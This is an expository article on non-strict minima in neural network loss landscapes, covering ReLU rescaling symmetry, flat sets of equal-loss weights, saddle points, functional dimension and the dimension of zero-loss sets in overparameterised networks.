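# Non-strict minima in neural network loss landscapes: sets of equal-loss weights and their effect on training

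## What is a non-strict minimum?

Training a neural network means adjusting a long list of numbers, its weights, to minimize its error on example data, which is called the training loss. A minimum of the loss is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. The minimum is strict if every small change increases the loss, and non-strict if some arbitrarily small changes leave the loss unchanged. Those changes lead to other, equally good settings, which usually lie along a continuous curve or surface.

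Minima in deep learning are usually non-strict. A network of ReLU neurons, a simple and common kind of unit, has no strict minima unless training adds a penalty on the weights. Much of classical optimisation theory assumes a single lowest point with the loss curving upward on all sides, so it must be modified before it applies to such networks. Non-strict minima are also relevant to an old dispute over whether trained networks do well on new data because their weights are in flat parts of the loss.

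### Weights, loss and curvature

A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer multiplies the result by the neuron's outgoing weights. Write θ for all the weights and biases together and f_θ(x) for the network's output on input x. For n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a common loss is half the average squared error:

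L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The gradient ∇L is the vector of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L, where η is the step size. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the loss's curvature. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction, positive where the loss bends up and negative where it bends down. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Because ReLU has a kink at zero, the Hessian may not exist at weights where a training example makes the input to a ReLU exactly zero. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) gives the example (x₂ReLU(x₁) + x₃ − 1)², which has a gradient at all its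 global minima but no Hessian at some of them.

### Strict, isolated and spurious

A point is a local minimum if some ball around it contains no point of lower loss. A local minimum is strict if some ball around it contains no other point with the same loss, and non-strict if every ball around it, however small, contains another point with the same loss. It is isolated if some ball around it contains no other local minimum. It is spurious if its loss is higher than the lowest achievable loss. Both strict and non-strict minima may or may not be spurious.

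An isolated local minimum is always strict. Every local minimum θ* has an open ball around it in which no point has lower loss. If θ* is not strict, the ball contains other points with the same loss, arbitrarily close to θ*. These points are also local minima, because no point in the ball has lower loss, so θ* is not isolated.

The converse fails, though it takes a contrived function to show it. The standard counterexample, which Gleich (2026), in *Unconstrained Minimization in 1D*, sets before students, is

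h(x) = x⁴(cos(1/x) + 2), with h(0) = 0.

The factor cos(1/x) + 2 always lies between 1 and 3, so h is positive everywhere except at 0, and 0 is a strict minimum. The slope of h is x²[sin(1/x) + 4x(cos(1/x) + 2)]. Close to 0 the second term is tiny, so the sign of the slope follows sin(1/x), which changes sign infinitely often as x shrinks. Each time the slope changes from negative to positive as x increases, h has another local minimum. These minima occur arbitrarily close to 0, so 0 is not isolated. *Fundamentals of Unconstrained Optimization* (Bryant, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that every isolated minimum is strict, but a strict minimum need not be isolated.

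The points of equal loss around a non-strict minimum need not form a curve. The function x⁴sin²(1/x), with value 0 at x = 0, is also zero at x = 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. These separate points converge on 0, so 0 is a non-strict minimum with no curve of equal loss through it. In neural networks, the relevant non-strict minima are those in continuous sets of equal-loss points.

### One neuron and one data point

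The smallest useful example has two weights. Take a single ReLU neuron without bias, with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, so that the network computes a·ReLU(wx). Give it one training example, the point (1, 1). For positive w the loss is

L(w, a) = ½(aw − 1)².

For positive w, the loss is zero exactly when aw = 1. These weights form one branch of a hyperbola in the (w, a) plane, which passes through (1, 1), (2, ½) and (100, 0.01) and rises steeply as w approaches zero. Every point on this curve is a global minimum, but none is strict, because nearby points on the curve also have zero loss. The network also computes the same function everywhere on the curve, because a positive w can be factored out of the ReLU: a·ReLU(wx) = aw·ReLU(x) = ReLU(x) for every input x.

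When w is negative, the neuron outputs zero on the training point, so the loss is ½ throughout this region. Every point in the region is also a non-strict local minimum, because the loss is constant around it. These minima are spurious, and gradient descent that starts at one never moves.

On the hyperbola aw = 1, the curvature of the loss ½(aw − 1)² is given by its Hessian. The second derivatives are a² with respect to w, w² with respect to a, and 2aw − 1 for the mixed term, which equals 1 when aw = 1. With coordinates ordered (w, a), the Hessian therefore has rows (a², 1) and (1, w²). Its determinant is a²w² − 1 = 0 and its trace is a² + w², so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + w². The eigenvector for 0 is (w, −a), which raises w and lowers a by the same proportion and is tangent to the curve. The other eigenvector, (a, w), is perpendicular to the curve.

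The loss is constant along the hyperbola, but the sharpness varies. It is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) derives the general rule that, for any loss of the form l(xy), the sharpness at a minimum is l″(xy)·(x² + y²), which grows without bound along the curve. The classical analysis of gradient descent requires a step size below 2 divided by the sharpness. A step size of 0.5 is small enough at (1, 1) but 2,500 times too large at (100, 0.01), although the two networks compute the same function.

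### Three things that "flat" can mean

A flat set is a connected, continuous set of weights that all have exactly the same loss, such as the hyperbola. A flat direction is a direction tangent to a flat set. If a minimum has a flat direction and the Hessian exists there, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. As Rebjock and Boumal (2024) point out in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, this is because the gradient is zero all along a smooth set of minima, so it does not change in the tangent directions.

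A minimum can have a zero Hessian eigenvalue and still be strict. For example, x⁴ has second derivative 0 at its minimum but rises on both sides. A minimum with low sharpness can also be strict, since the loss can curve upward very gently in every direction.

| Loss and minimum | Flat direction? | Zero Hessian eigenvalue? | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001x² at 0 | no | no | 0.002 |
| x⁴ at 0 | no | yes | 0 |
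| ½(aw − 1)² at (1, 1) | yes | yes | 2 |
| ½(aw − 1)² at (100, 0.01) | yes | yes | about 10,000 |

The last row is the one to remember: a minimum can be extremely sharp and have an exactly flat direction at the same time.

The literature uses "flat minimum" for all of these. The phrase goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, who meant a large connected region of weight space where the error "remains approximately constant". Josz finds no commonly agreed definition since then, and lists several rivals. Applied to the hyperbola, they disagree badly:

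- Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, call a local minimum flat whenever it is not strict. Every point of the hyperbola qualifies.
- Other authors reserve the word for the minima of least sharpness, as *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) does. Only (1, 1) qualifies.
- A third definition measures the volume of the region around the minimum where the loss stays below some small threshold. Here that region is a strip along the whole curve with infinite area, so the measure cannot tell one point from another.

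Even criteria based on the Hessian can select different minima. In matrix factorisation, where the weights are two matrices whose product should match a target, a criterion based on a scaled sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues selects only "balanced" minima, in which the two factors match in size in a precise sense. A criterion based on the largest eigenvalue also allows unbalanced minima.

Josz proposes ranking points by how much the loss can vary within a small ball around them, which also captures differences that don't appear in the Hessian. For example, every point on the line x₂ = 0 is a minimum of x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ with sharpness 2. But the fourth-order term makes the loss rise slightly faster away from the line as |x₁| grows, so only the origin is flat by Josz's definition. The difference matters in practice because gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps drifts along the line to the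 origin.

Strictness also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the one-neuron network with positive w is described by the single number p = aw, its loss is ½(p − 1)², which has one strict minimum at p = 1. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, argue for measuring curvature only after such a reduction, because the zero eigenvalue reflects redundant weights and not a property of the function. Zimmermann and colleagues also work in reduced coordinates, and prove that local minima and spurious minima carry over to the raw weights as long as no neuron's incoming weights are all zero. Strictness does not carry over, as the one-neuron case shows. Reduced coordinates are the natural choice for studying the function a network computes, but gradient descent runs on the raw weights, where the minima of the one-neuron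 network form a hyperbola.

### Well-behaved flat sets

Some flat sets are almost as convenient as a single strict minimum. A loss has the Morse–Bott property at a minimum if the nearby minima of equal loss form a smooth surface and the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to it. In Rebjock and Boumal's terms, the directions of zero curvature are exactly the surface's tangent directions. The hyperbola has this property everywhere, because the curvature across it, a² + w², is at least 2. For losses with continuous second derivatives, the property is equivalent to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, an inequality under which gradient descent converges quickly.

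The property can fail in two ways. First, the curvature can be zero in a direction in which the function rises. For example, x⁴ has a single minimum, at x = 0, and its curvature there is zero. Second, the set of minima may not be smooth. The minima of u²v² are the two axes of the plane, which cross at the origin, so the set is not a smooth curve there. At any other point (u, 0), the curvature across the axis is 2u², so the property holds, but this curvature shrinks to zero as u approaches zero.

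A set of equal-loss points is a set-wise strict minimum if it is surrounded by points of higher loss. For example, suppose a function of one variable is constant between −3 and −1 and rises on either side. No interior point of this plateau is a strict minimum, but the plateau as a whole is a set-wise strict minimum. If the function instead falls at one end, the interior points are still non-strict local minima, but a ball rolling along the plateau toward that end would reach lower values.

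In the one-neuron loss, the half-plane w < 0 is a set of non-strict minima that can be left without increasing the loss. Changing a to a positive value leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss then starts to fall as w increases past zero.

Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, call a set-wise strict minimum a basin and require the set to be compact, which rules out unbounded sets. Josz doesn't require compactness, so the hyperbola is set-wise strict under his definition but is not a basin under theirs, even though no nearby point off the curve has zero loss. The choice of definition therefore affects which minima a "no bad basins" theorem covers.

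### Strict and non-strict saddle points

Saddle points are critical points that are neither local minima nor local maxima. For them, "strict" refers to second derivatives, not to loss values as it does for minima. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, give the usual definition that a saddle is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, and non-strict otherwise.

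Without the ReLU, the one-neuron loss expands to ½ − aw + ½a²w². The term −aw curves downward along the line a = w, so the origin is a strict saddle. With three factors, the loss ½(xyz − 1)² expands to ½ − xyz + ½x²y²z². Its lowest non-constant term is cubic, so every second derivative at the origin is zero and the saddle is non-strict. The loss still decreases in some directions from the origin, but the Hessian can't be used to find them.

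The distinction matters because strict saddles repel gradient descent. Along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by about 1 − ηλ, which is more than 1. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) proves that, for a smooth loss and small enough steps, the starting points from which gradient descent ends at a strict saddle have total volume zero. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a counterpart for a loss with two ReLU neurons, in the limit of infinitely small steps.

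*Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) used an early, more restrictive definition. It called a function "strict saddle" if the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues at every local minimum and at least one negative eigenvalue at every other critical point. The one-neuron loss doesn't meet this definition because it has a hyperbola of minima, and neither does any other smooth loss with a non-strict minimum. Later work applies the term to each saddle separately, which allows flat sets of minima.

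No such general guarantee holds for non-strict saddles, though some are harmless. Achour and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, almost no starting point leads to the non-strict saddle at the origin of ½(xyz − 1)². Others do trap training. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) fit two ReLU neurons with output weights of opposite sign to a linear function of the input. One neuron should handle the inputs where the function is positive, and the other those where it is negative. If both neurons point the same way, one with strength c + 1 and the other with strength c, their outputs sum to a single ReLU, which fits half the inputs and outputs zero on the rest. Every c > 0 gives the same function and the same positive loss, so these saddles form a flat set. Gradient descent reaches this set from some starting weights and stops there. Tinaz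 and colleagues prove that training avoids these saddles when it starts from small random weights with the correct output signs, but their proof has to follow the weights along their whole path.

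## Why does every minimum of a ReLU network have flat directions?

If the weights going into a ReLU neuron are multiplied by a positive factor and the weights coming out of it are divided by the same factor, the network still computes the same function. This is true for any weights, including those at every minimum, whatever the training data. The minima of the one-neuron network form a hyperbola for the same reason, because moving along aw = 1 multiplies w and divides a by the same number.

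### The rescaling symmetry

The trade-off works because ReLU is positively homogeneous, which means ReLU(λt) = λ·ReLU(t) for every positive λ. If t is positive, both sides equal λt, and otherwise both are zero. A negative λ would break the equation, because it would swap the inputs that pass through with those that become zero.

Consider a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a. It contributes a·ReLU(w·x + b) to the next layer. Multiplying w and b by λ and dividing a by λ gives

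(a/λ)·ReLU(λw·x + λb) = (a/λ)·λ·ReLU(w·x + b) = a·ReLU(w·x + b).

The bias has to be rescaled along with the weights, or the neuron would switch on at different inputs. The factors cancel before the next layer applies its own ReLU, so the same step works at any depth if x is the previous layer's output. In *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur et al. (2017) state the symmetry for any feedforward ReLU network, with a separate λ for every hidden neuron. Terin (2026) tested it on a trained network with 20 hidden neurons in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*. Across 200 random rescalings, the average change in the output never exceeded 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

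Rescaling preserves the function but changes the gradient, so it affects training. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons on images of handwritten digits, starting once from ordinary random weights and once from a randomly rescaled copy of them. Both networks initially computed the same function, but training went far worse from the rescaled copy.

### Why no minimum is strict

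Let θ be a local minimum of the loss of any ReLU network trained without a penalty on the weights, and let h be any hidden neuron in the network.

Suppose first that at least one of the neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights or bias is nonzero. Rescaling the neuron by a factor λ close to 1, but not equal to it, changes at least one of these parameters and leaves the loss the same. The change can be as small as we like, so there are other points of equal loss arbitrarily close to θ, and θ is not a strict minimum.

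If all of the neuron's weights and its bias are zero, rescaling doesn't change them. But the incoming weights and bias can take any small values while the outgoing weights stay at zero. The neuron still contributes nothing to the next layer, so the loss is again unchanged at points arbitrarily close to θ.

The proof doesn't depend on the data or the loss function, and it uses no derivatives, so it also covers minima at the kinks of ReLU. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that the all-zero neuron is the only one that needs separate treatment, because any other neuron changes when λ differs from 1.

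The set of equal-loss weights can also fail to be smooth where a neuron's weights are all zero. Changing only its incoming weights or only its outgoing weights leaves the network's function the same, but changing both generally does not. These two kinds of change give two sets of equal-loss weights that cross at the all-zero point, much like the two axes that make up the minima of u²v².

The argument holds whether or not θ is a minimum, so every saddle point also has neighbours of equal loss. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) uses rescaling to turn one spurious minimum into infinitely many.

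A minimum need not have flat directions if training adds a penalty. Suppose training adds (μ/2)(a² + w²) to the one-neuron loss, with μ between 0 and 1. For positive w, the only minimum is at a = w = √(1 − μ). The Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 − 2μ and 2μ, both positive, so the minimum is strict. The eigenvalue 2μ is the curvature along the direction that was flat without the penalty.

Other architectures have their own symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey. Some of them are:

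| Component | Change that preserves the function | Resulting flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or leaky ReLU layer with h neurons | multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | up to h |
| Linear layer with h neurons | apply any invertible matrix to the incoming weights and its inverse to the outgoing weights | up to h² |
| tanh layer | flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | none |
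| Batch normalisation (which standardises a layer's values) | multiply the weights before it by a positive number | one per unit |
| Attention head with keys of size d | apply an invertible matrix to the query weights and undo it in the key weights | up to d² |

Because they use attention, the transformers behind language models have flat directions even when their neurons aren't ReLUs. In a tanh network, a sign flip changes the weights in a jump rather than gradually, so the proof above doesn't apply.

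### One direction per hidden neuron

Differentiating a neuron's rescaled weights (λw, λb, a/λ) with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives the flat direction (w, b, −a). In a network with one hidden layer, no two neurons share a weight, so the directions of different neurons are linearly independent.

A deeper network has exactly as many independent rescaling directions as hidden neurons, as long as each hidden neuron has a nonzero weight from the layer before it. The weight from neuron i to neuron j is outgoing for i and incoming for j, so rescaling both neurons multiplies it by λⱼ/λᵢ. This weight doesn't change if the two factors are equal, but no rescaling leaves all the weights unchanged unless every factor is 1. The weights from the input change by the first-layer factors alone, so they stay the same only if those factors are all 1. The second-layer factors must then be 1 as well, and so on through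 the network.

For example, take a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons with biases, and one output with a bias. It has

- 10 × 100 = 1,000 incoming weights,
- 100 hidden biases,
- 100 outgoing weights,
- 1 output bias,

or 1,201 parameters in all. Of the 1,201 dimensions of its weight space, 100 are rescaling directions, which leaves 1,101 that can change the function. At any minimum where the Hessian exists, at least 100 of its eigenvalues are zero.

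The share is smaller in wider networks because a neuron with 1,000 incoming weights still has only one rescaling direction. Reordering the hidden neurons also preserves the function, but it adds no flat directions because the reordered copies are separate points. A typical weight setting in this example has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ such copies.

### Neurons that are always off or always on

The fibre of a weight setting is the set of all settings that compute the same function on every possible input. All points in a fibre have equal training loss, because the loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples. Two settings with equal loss can still compute different functions, so Zhao and colleagues distinguish symmetries that preserve the whole function from those that preserve only the loss or the outputs on some of the data. Rescaling preserves the whole function, but many other flat directions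 come from symmetries of the second kind.

The simplest source of flat directions is a neuron that is off (w·x + b < 0) for every training example. Small changes to its weights and bias keep it off, so they don't change the training loss. In the example network, such a neuron has 12 flat directions (10 incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight) instead of one. Moving along them can still change the network's output on inputs outside the training set, where the neuron may be on. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) shows that inactive neurons can also cause spurious minima.

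A neuron that is on for every training example is linear on the data, with output a(w·x + b), so several such neurons add up to a single linear function. Suppose two neurons in the example network are always on. Together with the output bias, they have 25 parameters, but on the training data they determine only a linear function of 10 inputs, which has 10 slopes and one constant. At least 14 directions are therefore flat, compared with two from rescaling. Even one always-on neuron has an extra flat direction, because raising its bias b by a small t and lowering the output bias by a·t leaves the network's outputs on the training data unchanged.

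These directions lie within the fibre if the neuron is on for every possible input or off for every possible input. This can't happen in the first layer unless the neuron's incoming weights are all zero, because w·x + b takes both signs as x varies. It can happen in later layers, where the inputs are outputs of ReLUs and so are never negative. A neuron there is always off if its weights and bias are all negative, and always on if they are all positive. If each weight and bias is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, a neuron with n inputs has all-negative weights and bias with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or 1 in 2,048 for n = 10.

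*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that k always-on neurons in a layer typically add k² dimensions to the fibre beyond rescaling, provided k is less than both the number of inputs and the number of outputs of the layer. Mixing the neurons with an invertible matrix adds k² − k of these dimensions, and shifting their biases adds the other k.

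For networks with a single hidden layer, little else is left. Ramakrishnan proves that weight settings whose fibres contain only rescaled and reordered copies are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any given setting. The exceptions involve duplicate or useless neurons, or the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. For example, the identity makes these two networks equal:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

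ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

All three neurons have flipped sign, and the equality holds only because their incoming weight vectors happen to add up to zero. The two settings are far apart, so the sign flip by itself produces another copy of the minimum, not a flat direction.

### Functional dimension

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, define a measure of how many directions in weight space change the function. For any finite list of inputs, the network's outputs can be written as one long vector. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of this vector with respect to the weights, and its rank is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the outputs. The functional dimension is the largest rank over all finite lists of inputs, and the batch functional dimension is the rank for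 one particular list, such as the training set.

If the functional dimension is constant around a point, the fibre there has dimension equal to the number of parameters minus the functional dimension. Because of rescaling, the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, which is 1,101 in the example network.

The batch functional dimension can be far smaller, since it is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. With 50 training examples and one output, the weights can move in at least 1,151 of the 1,201 independent directions without changing any training output to first order.

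The functional dimension varies across weight space because a ReLU can hide what comes before it. Grigsby and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and a ReLU on its output:

ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + f·ReLU(cx + d) + g)

The network has seven parameters, a to g. If d is negative and the rest are positive, the function is constant, then rises, then rises more steeply. Five numbers describe it: two bend points, two slopes and a starting height. The functional dimension is therefore 5, and the fibre has two dimensions, both from rescaling. If a, b, d, e and g are negative and c and f are positive, the output ReLU removes the first neuron's contribution, and the function is zero up to some point and a straight line after it. Two numbers describe this function, so five dimensions of weight space are redundant.

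Functional dimension can vary within a fibre, the set of weight settings that compute the same function. For example, one architecture can compute ReLU(x + 1) as ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1) or as ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 2)). The functional dimension is at least 4 at the first setting and 2 at the second, so small changes to the weights can produce a wider range of functions from the first.

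Fibres can also be disconnected. The fibre of |x| in this network has two pieces, one for each choice of which neuron handles the positive inputs, and no path within the fibre connects them. Each piece is a flat set if |x| is a minimum.

Depth can add much more redundancy than rescaling does. Consider a chain of 100 ReLU layers with one neuron each. It has 200 parameters, but each layer can only scale, shift and clip the previous layer's output. The resulting function has at most two bends and a flat piece on one or both sides, and its functional dimension is at most 4. So at least 196 dimensions are redundant, and rescaling accounts for only 99 of them.

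### Hidden symmetries of deeper networks

Redundancy other than rescaling and reordering is called hidden symmetry. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four ways it arises. First, a neuron may always be off. Second, two neurons in adjacent layers may never be on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. Third, a later ReLU may output zero over a whole region of inputs, which erases the details that earlier layers computed there. Fourth, the outputs of a layer may all lie in a lower-dimensional plane, so a neuron in the next layer can change how it responds to points outside the plane without changing the network's output.

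They also measured how common hidden symmetries are in small networks with random weights, using 5,000 networks of each shape with input dimension equal to the width. The table shows the share of networks that reached the maximum functional dimension, which is a sign that they have no hidden symmetries.

| Width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
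| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries become more common as networks get deeper. They become less common as networks get wider, but only if the input dimension grows too. With the input dimension fixed at 5, wider hidden layers slightly lowered the share of networks without hidden symmetries. The method computes the rank on a finite sample of inputs, so it can miss directions that matter only for rare inputs and may understate how many networks have no hidden symmetries. The networks were untrained, so the experiments don't measure how the functional dimension changes during training.

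### What the fibres of three-layer networks look like

Since then, Gegenfurtner and colleagues have given an exact description for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers and an output layer. It covers networks whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and weights without exact coincidences. Whether the fibre contains anything beyond rescaled and reordered copies depends only on the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. It does if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

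- a second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is always off;
- a second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on;
- one first-layer neuron has positive weights to all second-layer neurons, while all other weights and biases in the second layer are negative.

The last condition produces a redundancy that exists only because one layer feeds into another. A small example is

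ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

Add t to x₁ inside its ReLU, and subtract t from the outer bias:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + t) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 − t).

The function is the same for every t ≥ −1. The outer neuron can be on only when x₁ > 1, where the inner ReLU passes x₁ + t through unchanged and the two shifts cancel. For smaller x₁, the outer neuron is off before and after the change, so moving the inner neuron's bend doesn't affect the output. Rescaling doesn't produce this flat direction, and the flat set extends indefinitely as t grows.

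Because only signs matter, we can bound how often a network has redundancy beyond rescaling and reordering. If both hidden layers have 10 neurons and the input has at least 10 dimensions, between 99.0% and 99.5% of weight settings have no such redundancy. With 5 neurons in each hidden layer, the share is between 84% and 92%. So in even modestly wide networks with two hidden layers, almost all of the redundancy comes from rescaling. The 2023 experiments suggest that this changes quickly as depth increases.

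In deeper networks, counting the flat directions of each pair of consecutive layers can miss some. For example, Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which neither the first two layers nor the last two have extra redundancy, but all three together do. The kinds of redundancy also affect training differently. Always-on neurons give rise to quantities that gradient flow conserves, but hidden bends like the one above do not.

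### Mass–direction coordinates

Rescaling is always possible, so it can be convenient to choose coordinates that it doesn't change. For a neuron without a bias whose incoming weights w are not all zero, Zimmermann and colleagues use the mass s = a‖w‖ and the direction u = w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The neuron's contribution is then s·ReLU(u·x). Rescaling multiplies ‖w‖ by λ and divides a by λ, so s and u stay the same, and each rescaling curve becomes a single point. For the one-neuron network with positive w, the mass is the product p = aw used earlier.

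A bias can be treated as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. In the example network, each neuron then has one mass and a direction with 10 degrees of freedom. The 100 neurons and the output bias together have 1,101 coordinates, the number left after removing the 100 rescaling directions.

Minima in mass and direction correspond to minima in the raw weights, because nearby points in one set of coordinates correspond to nearby points in the other. If the mass and direction change slightly, to s′ and u′, we can keep the old length ‖w‖ and set the incoming weights to ‖w‖u′ and the outgoing weight to s′/‖w‖. These raw weights are close to the old ones and have exactly the new mass and direction. So if one set of coordinates has a point of lower loss nearby, the other does too.

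Zimmermann and colleagues also give a larger example of a strict minimum that becomes non-strict in the raw weights. Their networks have two inputs and no biases, and the target function is the sum of three ReLU neurons of mass 1 with directions at 0°, 150° and 240°. A network with three neurons has a strict local minimum in its six mass–direction coordinates. In the nine raw weights, this point becomes a three-dimensional flat set, with one dimension for each neuron. They prove that the loss curves upward in all six directions in the mass–direction coordinates. In the raw weights, it therefore curves upward in the six directions perpendicular to the flat set, so the minimum has the Morse–Bott property.

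Mass–direction coordinates remove only the flat directions caused by rescaling. The loss still stays the same when a neuron with zero mass changes direction, or when neurons that share a direction divide their combined mass differently. A minimum can therefore be non-strict in these coordinates too.

They also discard the position along each rescaling curve, which Terin's coordinates keep. Rescaling by λ leaves log ‖w‖ + log ‖a‖ unchanged and increases log ‖w‖ − log ‖a‖ by 2 log λ. If both lengths are positive, the curve has exactly one point where they are equal, and rescaling by λ = √(‖a‖/‖w‖) reaches it from anywhere on the curve. On the hyperbola, for example, λ is ½ at (2, ½), and rescaling gives (1, 1), the minimum with the lowest sharpness.

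## How large is the set of zero-loss weights when parameters outnumber data?

Fitting n training examples exactly means solving n equations, one per example, for the d weights and biases. If d is larger than n, the solutions usually form a surface with d − n dimensions. In the 1,201-parameter network from the previous section, rescaling accounts for 100 flat directions, while fitting 200 training examples exactly leaves 1,001 in total.

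### Cooper's theorem

Cooper (2018) proved this count in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* for networks with a smooth activation function, d parameters and b outputs, trained with squared error on n examples with distinct inputs, where d is larger than bn. If any weights fit the data exactly, the zero-loss set is generically a smooth surface of dimension d − bn. That is, the result can fail for special labels, but an arbitrarily small change to the labels restores it.

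The proof uses the Jacobian J of the training outputs, which has a column for each of the d weights and a row for each output on each example, bn rows in all. Suppose J has rank bn at some zero-loss point. Small weight changes can then move each training output independently of the others. By the implicit function theorem, we can vary d − bn of the weights freely near this point and solve for the remaining bn weights that keep every output equal to its label. The zero-loss set therefore has d − bn dimensions near this point, with the free weights as coordinates. A direction v is tangent to the set exactly when Jv = 0, meaning that a small step along v changes no training output to first order.

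There may also be zero-loss points where J has lower rank. By Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth functions, such points exist only for a set of label vectors with total volume zero.

With a single training point (1, y), the one-neuron network without its ReLU has a smooth set of zero-loss weights unless y = 0. The network fits the point when aw = y, and J = (a, w). For y = 1, the solutions form a hyperbola, and J is never zero on it. For y = 0, they form the two axes, which cross at the origin, where J = (0, 0). Changing the label from 0 to 0.001 replaces the crossing axes with a smooth hyperbola.

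The theorem does not guarantee that any weights fit the data. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, no finite weights reach zero loss. For squared error, Cooper shows that one hidden layer with at least n neurons can fit any n examples with distinct inputs. To construct the weights, we choose a direction along which the inputs have different projections and sort the examples by projection. We give neuron j a threshold just below the projection of example j, so that it is on for example j and all later ones. The network's output on the first example then depends only on the first neuron's outgoing weight, its output on the second example depends only on the first two, and so on, so we can solve for the outgoing weights one at a time. This construction also works for ReLU.

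### Curvature at zero loss

The Jacobian also determines the Hessian at a zero-loss point. For a network with one output, write rᵢ = f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i. Differentiating the loss L = (1/2n) Σ rᵢ² twice gives

∇²L = (1/n)(JᵀJ + Σ rᵢ ∇²f_θ(xᵢ)).

At zero loss every rᵢ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the Hessian is JᵀJ/n. The curvature in a unit direction v is ‖Jv‖²/n, which is zero if v is tangent to the zero-loss set and positive otherwise. If J has full rank, the Hessian therefore has n positive eigenvalues and d − n zero ones (or bn and d − bn with b outputs), and the minimum has the Morse–Bott property. For the hyperbola aw = 1, J = (a, w), and JᵀJ is the Hessian computed earlier.

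At a minimum with positive loss the second term remains, so the rank of J no longer determines the number of zero eigenvalues.

### The network with 1,201 parameters

The example network has 10 inputs, 100 ReLU neurons and one output. ReLU is not smooth, but the count still holds away from its kinks, as explained below. If some weights fit the data, the zero-loss set has the following dimension for almost all labels:

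| Training examples | Dimension of the zero-loss set | Dimensions beyond rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,151 | 1,051 |
| 200 | 1,001 | 901 |
| 1,000 | 201 | 101 |

The 901 extra dimensions for 200 examples keep the training outputs fixed but generally change the function on other inputs.

With 2,000 examples there are more equations than unknowns, and for almost all labels no weights fit. Every minimum then has positive loss, and only the 100 rescaling directions are guaranteed. The same happens with 1,150 examples, even though that is fewer than the 1,201 parameters. Here d − n is 51, yet any solution would have at least 100 rescaling directions. These numbers don't conflict, because the rank of J can't exceed the functional dimension, which is at most 1,101. For almost all sets of 1,150 labels, the zero-loss set is therefore empty.

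Cooper's construction guarantees a fit for only 100 examples here, one per neuron, but a different construction can usually fit 200. We split the neurons into 50 pairs and give both neurons in a pair the same incoming weights and bias, with outgoing weights A and −A, so that their outputs cancel. We then shift the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by a small amount and the second's by the opposite amount. On every example where the pair is on, its output becomes 2A times a linear function of the input, whose coefficients are the shifts. The 50 pairs have 550 coefficients in total, which is usually enough to solve the 200 linear equations, one per example. A larger A makes the required shifts smaller, so we can choose A large enough that no neuron switches on or off for any example.

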